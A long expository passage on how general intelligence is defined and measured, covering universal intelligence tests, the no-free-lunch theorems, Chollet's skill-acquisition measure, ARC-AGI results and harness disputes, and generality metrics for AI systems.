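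Small changes to the machine, such as the number of symbols on its tape, did not affect the general pattern. This is weak evidence that the choice of reference machine matters little, since Legg and Veness tried only one basic design. They suggest that a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics would make the test more relevant to the real world, although it would be much harder to build.

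*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) proposed an "anytime" test for any biological or artificial system, present or future. According to the technology magazine New Atlas, the examiner can stop the test at any moment, and a longer test gives a more accurate score. In 2011, a team that included Hernández-Orallo and Dowe compared people with a simple Q-learning program in interactive worlds. Each world had three, six or nine randomly connected states, and the rewards followed a fixed random path. According to Legg and Veness, the people did no better than the program.

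Few would conclude that the program was as intelligent as the people. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than they suit humans. For most problems, people draw heavily on their knowledge of objects, language and other people, which was useless in these worlds. The result is a practical example of what Leike and Hutter proved, that an agent's score depends on how well its assumptions match those of the test.

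Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses a language model to put human knowledge into the reference machine. The test updates his 1998 C-test, which asked people to continue letter series such as a, d, g, j. In the new version, a "program" can be an English phrase, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" for the series Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. A minimal machine would need a long program for this list, but a language model needs only the phrase.

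The test measures difficulty with a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity, which Leonid Levin devised. It adds a charge for running time to the length of the program:

Kt = program length + log₂(running time)

Length here measures how unlikely the phrase is under the language model, given the start of the series, rather than how many letters it has. Running time is the number of tokens the model processes and produces while working out the continuation.

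Hernández-Orallo gave 51 series to 12 models. Difficulty and success had a rank correlation of −0.79. Counting running time as part of difficulty made almost no difference, since the correlation without it was −0.78. The models' abilities correlated at 0.76 with their scores on the Epoch index. A small model could also certify problems that much stronger ones usually failed, so the method can estimate how hard a problem is before any model solves it.

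The reference machine mattered more, since a smaller model from the same family could certify only 32 series and often rated them as more complex. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the test favours English and Western culture, but argues that other language models could replace the reference machine. The test also has no environments to explore. Legg and Veness made the same criticism of the original C-test, because an agent that only continues a series never has to decide which action would teach it something.

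## No-free-lunch theorems and whether general intelligence is possible

Legg and Hutter's measure gives simple environments more weight. If every possible problem counted equally instead, no learner would do better on average than any other. David Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, proved this for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search in 1997. These results, known as the *no-free-lunch theorems*, can look like a proof that no intelligence is general.

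### The two theorems

The 1996 theorem is about learning from labelled examples. A *target* is a function that gives each of a finite number of inputs a label, such as "spam" or "not spam" for every possible email up to a certain length. A learner sees the correct labels for some inputs, its training set d, and guesses the rest. A learning algorithm is any fixed rule for getting from the training set to the guesses. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, counts errors only on inputs outside the training set, because a learner could get the others right by memorising them. Suppose that every target is equally likely and that the error is the share of wrong labels. Then for any two algorithms A and B, and any training set that leaves some inputs unseen,

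E(error | d, A) = E(error | d, B)

where E is the expected value. If there are only two labels, both sides equal 50%.

The 1997 theorem is about searching for an input with a high or low value, such as the shortest delivery route. In the set-up of Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, an algorithm checks the value of one point, uses the result to choose the next, and never checks the same point twice. After m checks it has a list of m values. For any particular list and any two algorithms,

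Σ P(list | f, m, A) = Σ P(list | f, m, B)

where both sums run over every function f from the finite set of points to the finite set of possible values. Any score that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average for every algorithm. (Running time is outside the theorem.) An algorithm that always moves downhill will, on this average, find high points just as well as one that always moves uphill.

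### A proof for three inputs

Three inputs, a, b and c, can each be labeled yes or no, so there are 2³ = 8 possible targets. If a learner has seen that a and b are both yes, two targets fit, one that labels c yes and one that labels it no. The learner has the same data in both cases, so it gives the same answer and is right in one. The same happens for the other three labelings of a and b. Every rule is therefore right about c for exactly four of the eight targets, or 50%.

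Larger cases work the same way. If k inputs remain unseen, 2ᵏ targets fit the data. For each unseen input, half of these targets give the output yes and half give no.

The tie covers the full distribution of mistakes as well as the average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier breakfasts turned out. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history.

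An equally small example applies to search, where the aim is to find an input labelled yes. Whichever input an algorithm checks first, it finds a yes for four of the eight targets. The second check finds a yes for two of the remaining four, so every algorithm finds one within two checks for six of the eight targets.

The learning theorem also covers ways of choosing between algorithms. In *cross-validation*, a researcher holds back part of the data, sees which algorithm predicts it best, and uses that one. Anti-cross-validation uses the algorithm that predicted it worst. Averaged over all targets, the two methods perform equally well. Wolpert (2020) admits in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that it is difficult to produce a target for which anti-cross-validation wins, although the theorem guarantees that its wins and losses balance.

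### The argument against general intelligence

To get from the theorems to the conclusion that general intelligence is impossible, we need three premises:

1. Anything that learns follows some rule that takes it from data to conclusions.
2. When all possible problems count equally, every such rule does no better on average than guessing.
3. A generally intelligent system would have to do better than guessing on that same average.

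It follows that nothing is generally intelligent, including people.

The no-free-lunch theorems apply to rules that fully specify a conclusion for any data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald suggest that everyday human reasoning may not work this way. This would not help a defender of general AI much, because a computer program does follow such a rule.

The weak premise is that a generally intelligent system must succeed when all logically possible problems matter equally. Almost all of those problems are meaningless. For example, listing a target's yes-or-no labels for 100 inputs takes 100 bits, and at most one such target in 512 has a description at least ten bits shorter. The rest are close to random lists. If every target is equally likely, each unseen label is in effect a coin toss, whatever the learner has already seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues that calls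 this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Failure to learn there is not a sign of limited intelligence, because the labels have no pattern that any system could use to predict the rest.

Prediction rules no longer perform equally well when the possible targets have unequal probabilities. Suppose that in the three-input case, the two targets that give every input the same label have a probability of 30% each, and the other six share the remaining 40% equally. A rule that predicts the third label will match the first two whenever those agree is right about 73% of the time, compared with about 27% for a rule that predicts the opposite. When the first two labels differ, no rule has an advantage.

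An earlier proof established exactly when all search algorithms have the same average performance, according to abstracts collected on Martin Sewell's website *No Free Lunch Theorems*. If all the targets in a set are equally likely, this happens only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that whenever it contains a target, it also contains every target made by shuffling the same values among the inputs. A set of realistic landscapes would not meet this condition unless it also included every landscape made by shuffling the heights of one already in the set. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint built on this result, proving that only a negligible share of all possible sets meet the condition and arguing that the sets people encounter in practice are unlikely to.

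### Whether the world's structure is enough

Wolpert and Macready agree that the problems people face are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. But they argue that structure alone doesn't justify any particular algorithm. If the real world favoured exceptions over patterns, a rule that expected patterns to break would do better. They also prove that the algorithms again perform equally well when averaged over all the ways of weighting the targets. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this new average makes the same kind of assumption, because it treats all the weightings equally, and nobody has justified that either. In 2020 Wolpert wrote that the theorems should "in no sense" be interpreted as advocating a uniform distribution, which is a tool for proving other results.

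Much of this dispute is about justification. David Hume asked in the eighteenth century how anyone could show, without relying on past experience, that the past is a guide to the future. General intelligence does not require an answer to his question, because an agent will do well if its assumptions suit its world, even if it cannot prove in advance that they do.

General intelligence requires that very different real problems have enough in common for one learner to handle them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that they do, because real data tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity and neural networks tend to prefer simple explanations.

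In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. They then trained computer vision networks on these images. The networks predicted the labels well, even though they are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which is false of columns in a table. The researchers also calculated how well a preference for simplicity alone should guarantee that the networks do on new data, and this accounted for most of the networks' actual performance.

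Another experiment tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer, and the largest version had a stronger bias towards simple sequences than much smaller ones. GPT-3 could have learned this bias from its training text, but untrained GPT-2 models with random weights also produced simple sequences of ones and zeros far more often than complex ones.

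These results are good evidence that one kind of learner can suit many unrelated subjects. They are weaker evidence about real problems in general, because researchers tend to collect data where they expect a pattern. Low complexity also doesn't guarantee that a problem can be learned, since a short encryption program can produce output that looks random to every known learner. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, fail at some simple problems with a recursive structure.

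### Inductive bias

A learner's *inductive bias* is the set of assumptions that lead it to prefer some explanations of its data over others. The rule that expects the third label to match the first two has an inductive bias, and so does the rule that expects the opposite. Goldblum and colleagues think the no-free-lunch theorems "should play no part" in discussions of inductive bias. This goes too far, because part of the result holds without assuming that all problems are equally likely.

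According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the part of the no-free-lunch theorems that survives is that any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. A short construction proves this for programs that predict the next digit in a sequence of ones and zeros. For any such program, we can build a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the program predicts from the digits before it. The program is wrong every time, however much data it gets. Yet the sequence is computable, and a program written to generate it would predict every digit.

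Some learners can still be better than others even if none is best. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite work by the philosopher Gordon Belot on predicting infinite sequences, showing that for certain standards of success, every algorithm has a rival that succeeds in all the same cases and in others too.

They also argue that many standard methods are designed to use a *model* as well as data. The model is a set of candidate hypotheses supplied by a researcher, and the algorithm picks the one that best fits the data. It can be proved that, with enough data, this does nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the set. This gives a reason to prefer the best-fitting hypothesis to the worst-fitting one, and cross-validation to its opposite, without assuming that the world in general is easy to learn. But someone still has to choose the set, and if an AI system chooses it, the whole system is again a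 rule that goes from data alone to conclusions, with its own bias.

### "General" and "universal"

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He objected that people use the term for human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." People are bad at chess, for instance, because they can't remember enough possible continuations.

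Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". A universal system would succeed at every possible problem, whereas a general one needs to succeed only at a wide range of them. Hassabis accepted that, because of the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. But he called brains "extremely general" and thought it remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

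Hassabis's distinction seems right, and the chess example does little to undermine it. Machines play better because people's level of skill at chess is limited, which doesn't show that people have a narrow range of skills. LeCun has also argued that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of the possible ways to sort images into two classes. A million yes-or-no signals from the eye can form 2^1,000,000 different images, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort them. But this count again gives every logically possible problem equal importance. Nearly all the sortings are random lists that no physical system could store, so by this standard every possible machine is specialised too.

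Hassabis's second argument is less convincing. He argued that a general system's architecture is "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that brains and AI models are approximately such systems. If he meant that a single learner could work out any computable pattern from examples, the sequence built to contradict that learner's predictions is a counterexample. He may have meant only that, for each computable task, some course of training would produce a system that can do it. That claim is more plausible, but we can infer little from it about how much a real brain learns in a lifetime.

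The two disagree more about terminology than about what machines can do. LeCun said at Columbia University that "humans are highly specialized" but also that machines could reach human-level intelligence (Columbia Engineering, *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*). He proposes replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*).

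Both positions are consistent with the weaker claim that any intelligence is general only relative to a class of problems. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds this into a definition. Whether an agent counts as an AGI depends on a family of tasks, the probability of each task, the measure of performance, and the resources the agent may use. The probabilities matter because an agent that does well at one task and badly at another passes if only the first ever comes up and fails if only the second does. Majumdar concludes that calling a system an AGI without specifying these four things is undefined rather than false.

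Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the likelihoods of tasks can make an AGI stop being one, but the theorem offered in support is weaker than this claim. Suppose the definition allows an agent to fail 5% of the time, and an agent would fail only at a task that currently never comes up. It remains an AGI until that task makes up more than 5% of the total. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the agent is already at the 5% limit.

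A system can have general intelligence without being able to solve every problem, just as a bear is an omnivore without being able to eat everything. The range of problems that people or machines can handle has to be found by experiment, and the theorems do not limit machines to the human range. A machine could outperform people on every problem anyone cares about and still match their average over all possible problems, because it would do worse on problems nobody needs to solve, such as completing random lists.

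## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

A high score may owe more to a learner's designers than to the learner, because designers can supply the assumptions it needs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill at almost any single task by building in knowledge of it or by training on enough examples. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, calls this "buying" skill. Deep Blue, for example, could not learn checkers, which a strong human chess player would pick up in an afternoon, but nobody could tell this from its chess results.

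### Chollet's measure

Chollet proposes to measure how much new skill a system gains for the knowledge and practice it uses. In simplified form,

Intelligence = average over tasks of GD / (P + E)

P stands for *priors*, the relevant knowledge a system has at the start. E stands for *experience*, the relevant information it gets from practice. GD, the *generalisation difficulty*, is the share of the solution that the system has to work out because neither its priors nor its experience contains it. If the test questions only repeat the practice questions, GD is zero, so memorising the answers adds nothing to the system's score.

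Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task, GD is the same for both, and both start with priors worth 100 units. One needs 10 units of practice and the other needs 10,000. Their scores are GD/110 and GD/10,100, so the first system is about 92 times as efficient.

Chollet's measure accounts for priors so that what a system already knows isn't mistaken for intelligence. A Spanish speaker will usually learn Italian faster than a Korean speaker will, but mostly because someone who knows Spanish already knows much of what there is to learn. Block's lookup table scores zero on Chollet's measure, though not on Legg and Hutter's, because it contains every answer from the start.

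Chollet's full version also averages over possible courses of practice and lets researchers give some tasks more weight than others. It expresses the quantities in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly. It also needs a limited class of tasks, as does any measure to which the no-free-lunch theorems don't apply. For its class, ARC Prize uses the skills that people can acquire, and it defines AGI as a system that can acquire any of them as efficiently as a person.

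### What a trained model already knows

It is unclear whether a language model's training on much of the internet counts as priors or as experience. The choice doesn't affect the denominator, because the formula adds the two together, but leaving the training out would greatly change the result. Suppose both systems in the example had also gained 100,000 units of relevant knowledge from earlier training. Their totals would be 100,110 and 110,100, and the first system would be only 1.1 times as efficient as the second, instead of 92 times.

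Word counts are a misleading way to compare how efficiently people and models learn. If a person takes in 10 million words a year for 30 years, and a model trains on 15 trillion, the model has had 50,000 times as much text. But only relevant information counts in Chollet's measure, and most of the internet has no bearing on any particular puzzle. The person has also spent 30 years looking at and handling things, with a brain that had evolved to do so. Nobody knows how to convert text, physical experience and evolved abilities into the same units.

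Chollet's practical solution is to choose tasks that give nobody much of a head start. His tests rely only on "core knowledge", which includes the ideas that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical, and that one thing can be inside another. Psychologists think people have such ideas from very early in life. If a test needs nothing else, the priors are roughly equal for everyone, and researchers can compare experience alone.

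### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, appeared with Chollet's paper in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill in every enclosed shape. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, which is meant to make memorising useless.

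For years, AI systems did badly. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the latest version. OpenAI's models went from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, Chollet noted in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024). Then o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet said that o3 could adapt to new tasks, an ability earlier GPT models had never shown.

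ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle, which raised people's average solving time from 30 seconds to about 300. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 93.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win, so the player has to experiment. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. To check that each game was new, the designers tested whether one short program could solve two games. They also made the hidden games harder than the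 public ones and gave them different mechanics.

The scoring penalises wasted moves. If people need h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, its score for the level is

(h/a)²

with a cap slightly above 1. An AI that takes 100 actions where people take 10 scores 1%, and one that takes 20 scores 25%. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. Thinking is free, since only actions that affect the game count.

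### The scores and what they compare

At the launch, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. Eight months later, one scored 100%.

| Model | Time (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
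| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness is a minimal interface shared by every company's models. The Provider Adapter uses memory features that each company designed for its own models. The standard-harness scores for the last three rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, which reports results the foundation announced on 4 December.

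The same announcement covered contests for systems that run offline on limited hardware. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. These systems show how hard it is to keep a score from reflecting skill that developers built in. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the contests' public leaderboards. It used an openly available language model, but Frieder attributes the result to many separate design and training choices, so the score partly reflects Frieder's own intelligence.

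ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, not that the typical tester scored 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that testers averaged 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but it is plausible. The baseline for each level leaves out people who failed to finish it, and squaring sharply lowers the score for even moderate inefficiency, so a player who always took 44% more actions than the baseline would score 48%. The gap at launch was still huge, with models below 1% and the average human at perhaps 50%.

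GPT-6 Astra closed the gap in efficiency between AI systems and people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model with its Provider Adapter used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could win. Instead, once a frontier model has worked out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next. This is good evidence that it was modelling the games rather than trying actions at random.

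It is weaker evidence that Astra learns as efficiently as a person in Chollet's sense. The number of actions measures experience within the game, which is only part of E, and the test assumes that P is about equal for everyone. The foundation's own paper gives a reason to doubt this for the earlier tests. A developer can repeatedly have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, until few kinds of puzzle are unfamiliar. The paper concludes that this had happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, perhaps by accident. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colours that the tests assign to each number, although its instructions mentioned neither the tests nor the colours.

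Training on millions of invented games could have helped Astra with ARC-AGI-3 in the same way. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI did this, and such training should help less with the hidden games, whose mechanics differ from the public ones. But ARC Prize cannot measure how much a model already knew. If Astra had practised on many similar games, we would expect it to need fewer actions than a beginner, just as we expect a Spanish speaker to learn Italian quickly.

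### Whether the harness belongs to the system

Switching harnesses changed Astra's score by more than the gap between the best models in the table. ARC Prize considers the two harnesses to measure different things and reports both results. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises a long history instead of cutting off the oldest part.

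The foundation at first allowed no special harness on its official leaderboard, with good reason. It had hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness had supplied a strategy that suited some games but was useless in others. In terms of Chollet's formula, its designers had added to the system's priors.

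OpenAI objected that the official harness discarded the models' private reasoning after every action, although they normally keep it. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each move from a record of past moves and brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness deleted the earliest part. With both problems fixed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The original test resembled testing the amnesiac from the earlier examples and blaming the result on poor reasoning.

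Chollet replied that testers may not use a harness made for the benchmark, or one that contains knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. They may use general settings that are available to every customer, as long as they report the settings and their cost. This seems the right place to draw the line. Hints about puzzle games are closer to coaching, whereas a memory that works the same way for a puzzle, a spreadsheet and a legal contract is as much a part of the system as a person's memory is part of the person.

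ARC Prize still thinks that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the standard harness. A competent person who had to rely on written notes could probably manage these games too, although more slowly. So the lower score does reflect a weakness in Astra, which is poor at deciding what to write down for later. This weakness matters less to people who will always use the model with its memory on.

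Retained reasoning may explain only part of the gap. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", and between 98.0% and 99.9% at the other settings. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. For these games, how a system manages a long history seems to matter more than how long it reasons before each move.

### Data and computing power

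The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach complains that current AI models need far more data and computing power than a brain does. Within an ARC-AGI-3 game, Astra now needs less data than a person, but it still uses far more computing power. The best run cost ARC Prize $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while it paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The foundation also estimated that the electricity a brain would use costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. Comparing that figure with the price of using a model exaggerates the difference, because the model's price also covers hardware and profit.

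The stronger part of the complaint concerns training data from before the test. *Sample efficiency* is how much a system learns from each example, and some researchers have pursued it by training on almost nothing but the puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using about a thousand puzzles and no internet text. The network solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. In the 2026 contest, a larger network also trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

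Another approach replaces data with built-in knowledge. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that starts with hand-coded ideas about objects and shapes and searches for a short rule that fits the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. The hand-coded ideas count as priors under Chollet's measure, but they are meant to match the ones people bring to the test, which makes the comparison with people unusually fair.

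These systems show that a learner can make progress on such puzzles without training on trillions of words, but they have not shown that it can match the best models that way. Vakde's network also cannot write a contract, whereas a language model's training data serves thousands of tasks. Counting all of that data toward one puzzle would make the language model look less efficient than it is.

### A solved test and a general learner

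OpenAI based its announcement that AGI had arrived largely on the 99.9% score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it warned that solving it would not prove that AGI had been achieved, and it repeated this in September while calling Astra's result a major milestone. The games are small and fully predictable, and each has a fixed goal, while real problems often have none of these features.

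The definition has stayed the same even though the foundation has replaced each test as models approached full marks, which a sceptic might see as moving the goalposts. The definition covers any skill that a person can acquire, and no finite set of puzzles can cover that. A low score on one test can therefore refute the claim that a system learns as efficiently as people do, but a perfect score only rules out that test as a counterexample. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Its April paper had already discussed invention, describing machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation as "still well outside our reach".

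Results from ordinary work suggest that exceptions remain. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. This shows that success in unfamiliar games is a poor guide to success in an unfamiliar job, though it doesn't isolate learning, since a model could fail at such work for other reasons.

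### Does efficiency matter?

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that what people ordinarily mean by intelligence is just efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. A more practical objection is that people who use or fear AI care about what it can ultimately do. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, regardless of how a system learned to do it. ARC Prize calls automating such work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

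The objection is stronger because a trained AI system can be copied. If a person needs 10 units of practice to learn a skill, a million people need 10 million units in total. An AI system that needs 10,000 units can learn the skill once, and its developer can then make a million copies. That comes to 0.01 units per copy, a thousandth of what each person needs. Gubrud's warning about machines that replace soldiers and workers would apply to such a system as much as to a quick learner.

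Learning efficiency matters most when there are few examples to train on, as with a new disease, an unprecedented financial crisis or an unexplored scientific question. Money cannot buy more examples in time. A system's existing skills can show which jobs it could take over today, but how quickly it learns is more useful for predicting how it would cope with a problem its developers did not foresee.

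## What makes intelligence general: breadth, transfer, autonomy and open-endedness

Quick learning is one reason to call a system generally intelligent, and there are at least four others. *Breadth* is how many kinds of task the system handles. *Transfer* is whether learning one kind of task makes it better at others. *Autonomy* is how long it can work without help. *Open-endedness* is whether it keeps producing new results that others can learn from. A capable person has some of each, so we rarely need to say which one we mean when we call a person intelligent.

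Machines can have breadth, transfer, autonomy or open-endedness without the other three. Ten thousand narrow programs behind a switchboard that routes each request to the right one would have breadth without transfer. A model that does almost everything well but learns nothing lasting after its training is broad but not open-ended. A research system that works unsupervised for weeks on one branch of chemistry has autonomy but little breadth. An accountant who has never had another profession may also have narrow expertise, but could probably learn a new one.

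| Case | Breadth | Transfer | Autonomy | Open-endedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | Very high | None | Low | None |
| Model that has stopped learning | Very high | Only during training | Depends on the task | Disputed |
| Accountant | Low | High | High | Modest |
| Research system | Very low | Perhaps none | High | High in its field |

If general intelligence meant only breadth, a switchboard that routes each request to one of 10,000 specialized programs would have it. But improving its French program would not improve its Spanish one. The switchboard would also fail on requests that combine skills in ways nobody planned for, and 10,000 skills make about 50 million pairs. To handle such requests, it would have to split them up, send the parts to suitable programs and combine the answers. A switchboard that could do this reliably would itself be the general intelligence, and the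 programs would be its tools.

The accountant has few current skills but could learn many more. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *actual* generality, which concerns the skills a system already has, from *potential* generality, its capacity to acquire skills in many domains. People who call the accountant generally intelligent mean potential generality, whereas most tests of AI systems measure actual generality.

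### Breadth up to a level of difficulty

Counting tasks is a crude way to measure breadth, because it treats a failure on an easy task the same as a failure on a hard one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose that an agent is fully general if it succeeds at every task up to some level of difficulty, even if it fails at everything harder.

Their example has two agents that each answer 24 questions from six tasks and get 15 right. Agent A gets some questions right in every task, while agent B fails two tasks completely, so A looks more general. But sorting the questions by difficulty makes B look more general. B does consistently well on the easy questions and fails on the hard ones, while A makes mistakes at every level of difficulty because it always gets one kind of question wrong, however easy.

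To turn this into a measure, let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. Its *capability* is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Its *spread* measures how far its successes are scattered beyond the easiest tasks:

S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. Suppose tasks are distributed evenly across difficulties from 0 to 8, and two agents each solve 62.5% of them. One solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond. Its capability is 5 and its spread is √(2 × 12.5 − 25) = 0, so its generality is infinite. The other solves 62.5% of the tasks at every difficulty. Its capability is also 5, but its spread is √(2 × 20 − 25), or about 3.9, so its generality is only 0.26. An agent that solved only the tasks above difficulty 3 would have the same capability and a generality of 0.18, the lowest possible in this case.

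A weak system can therefore be perfectly general. A perfectly general system is also predictable, because it can do every task easier than the hardest one it can do. Of two perfectly general systems, the more capable one can do everything the other can, so a single scale is enough to rank them.

Unlike g, the measure also applies to a single agent. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 maze problems to 496 people, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance, but some individuals were very general. In a test of continuing letter series, two programs built around arithmetic patterns solved some difficult series but failed at simple ones with other kinds of pattern, so they were less general than most of the people.

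The measure depends on how difficulty is defined, since a sum that is hard for people may be trivial for a calculator. If difficulty means the time a person needs, an AI system with a jagged profile will have a large spread, but on a scale based on computing steps, people might have the jagged profile. On one benchmark of simple interactive environments, Q-learning programs scored as more general than people of similar capability. The measure also does not account for how an agent succeeds, so the switchboard would count as perfectly general if its programs covered every task up to some difficulty.

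Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, welcome this indifference to causes. They want researchers to stop asking whether models are intelligent and instead measure generality, which requires no belief in a hidden mental capacity. They define generality as average performance over a distribution of tasks. Later they argue, correctly but against their own definition, that an average cannot distinguish an agent that fails only at hard tasks from one that fails only at trivial ones.

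### Training on one skill and testing others

The "deep" and "contingent" explanations of correlated test scores predict different results when developers train a model on a single skill. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *When Domains Interact* with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. They trained one copy on mathematics, one on science, one on logic problems about who is lying, and one on assorted puzzles, with 5,000 problems each. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a problem and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

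| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Reinforcement learning on any subject seems to improve the model's mathematics, but its logic improves much only with training on logic. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's original training text already contained a great deal of mathematics, and that reinforcement learning of any kind made the model better at using it.

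Some of the gains may have little to do with reasoning. The science questions have four options, so guessing should score 25%, but the untrained model scored about 10% and the copy trained on mathematics reached only 20%. A score below chance usually means the model isn't giving its answers in a form the scoring program can read. On the mathematics test, the untrained model scored about 40%, whereas Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured 71.6% for the same model on the same test.

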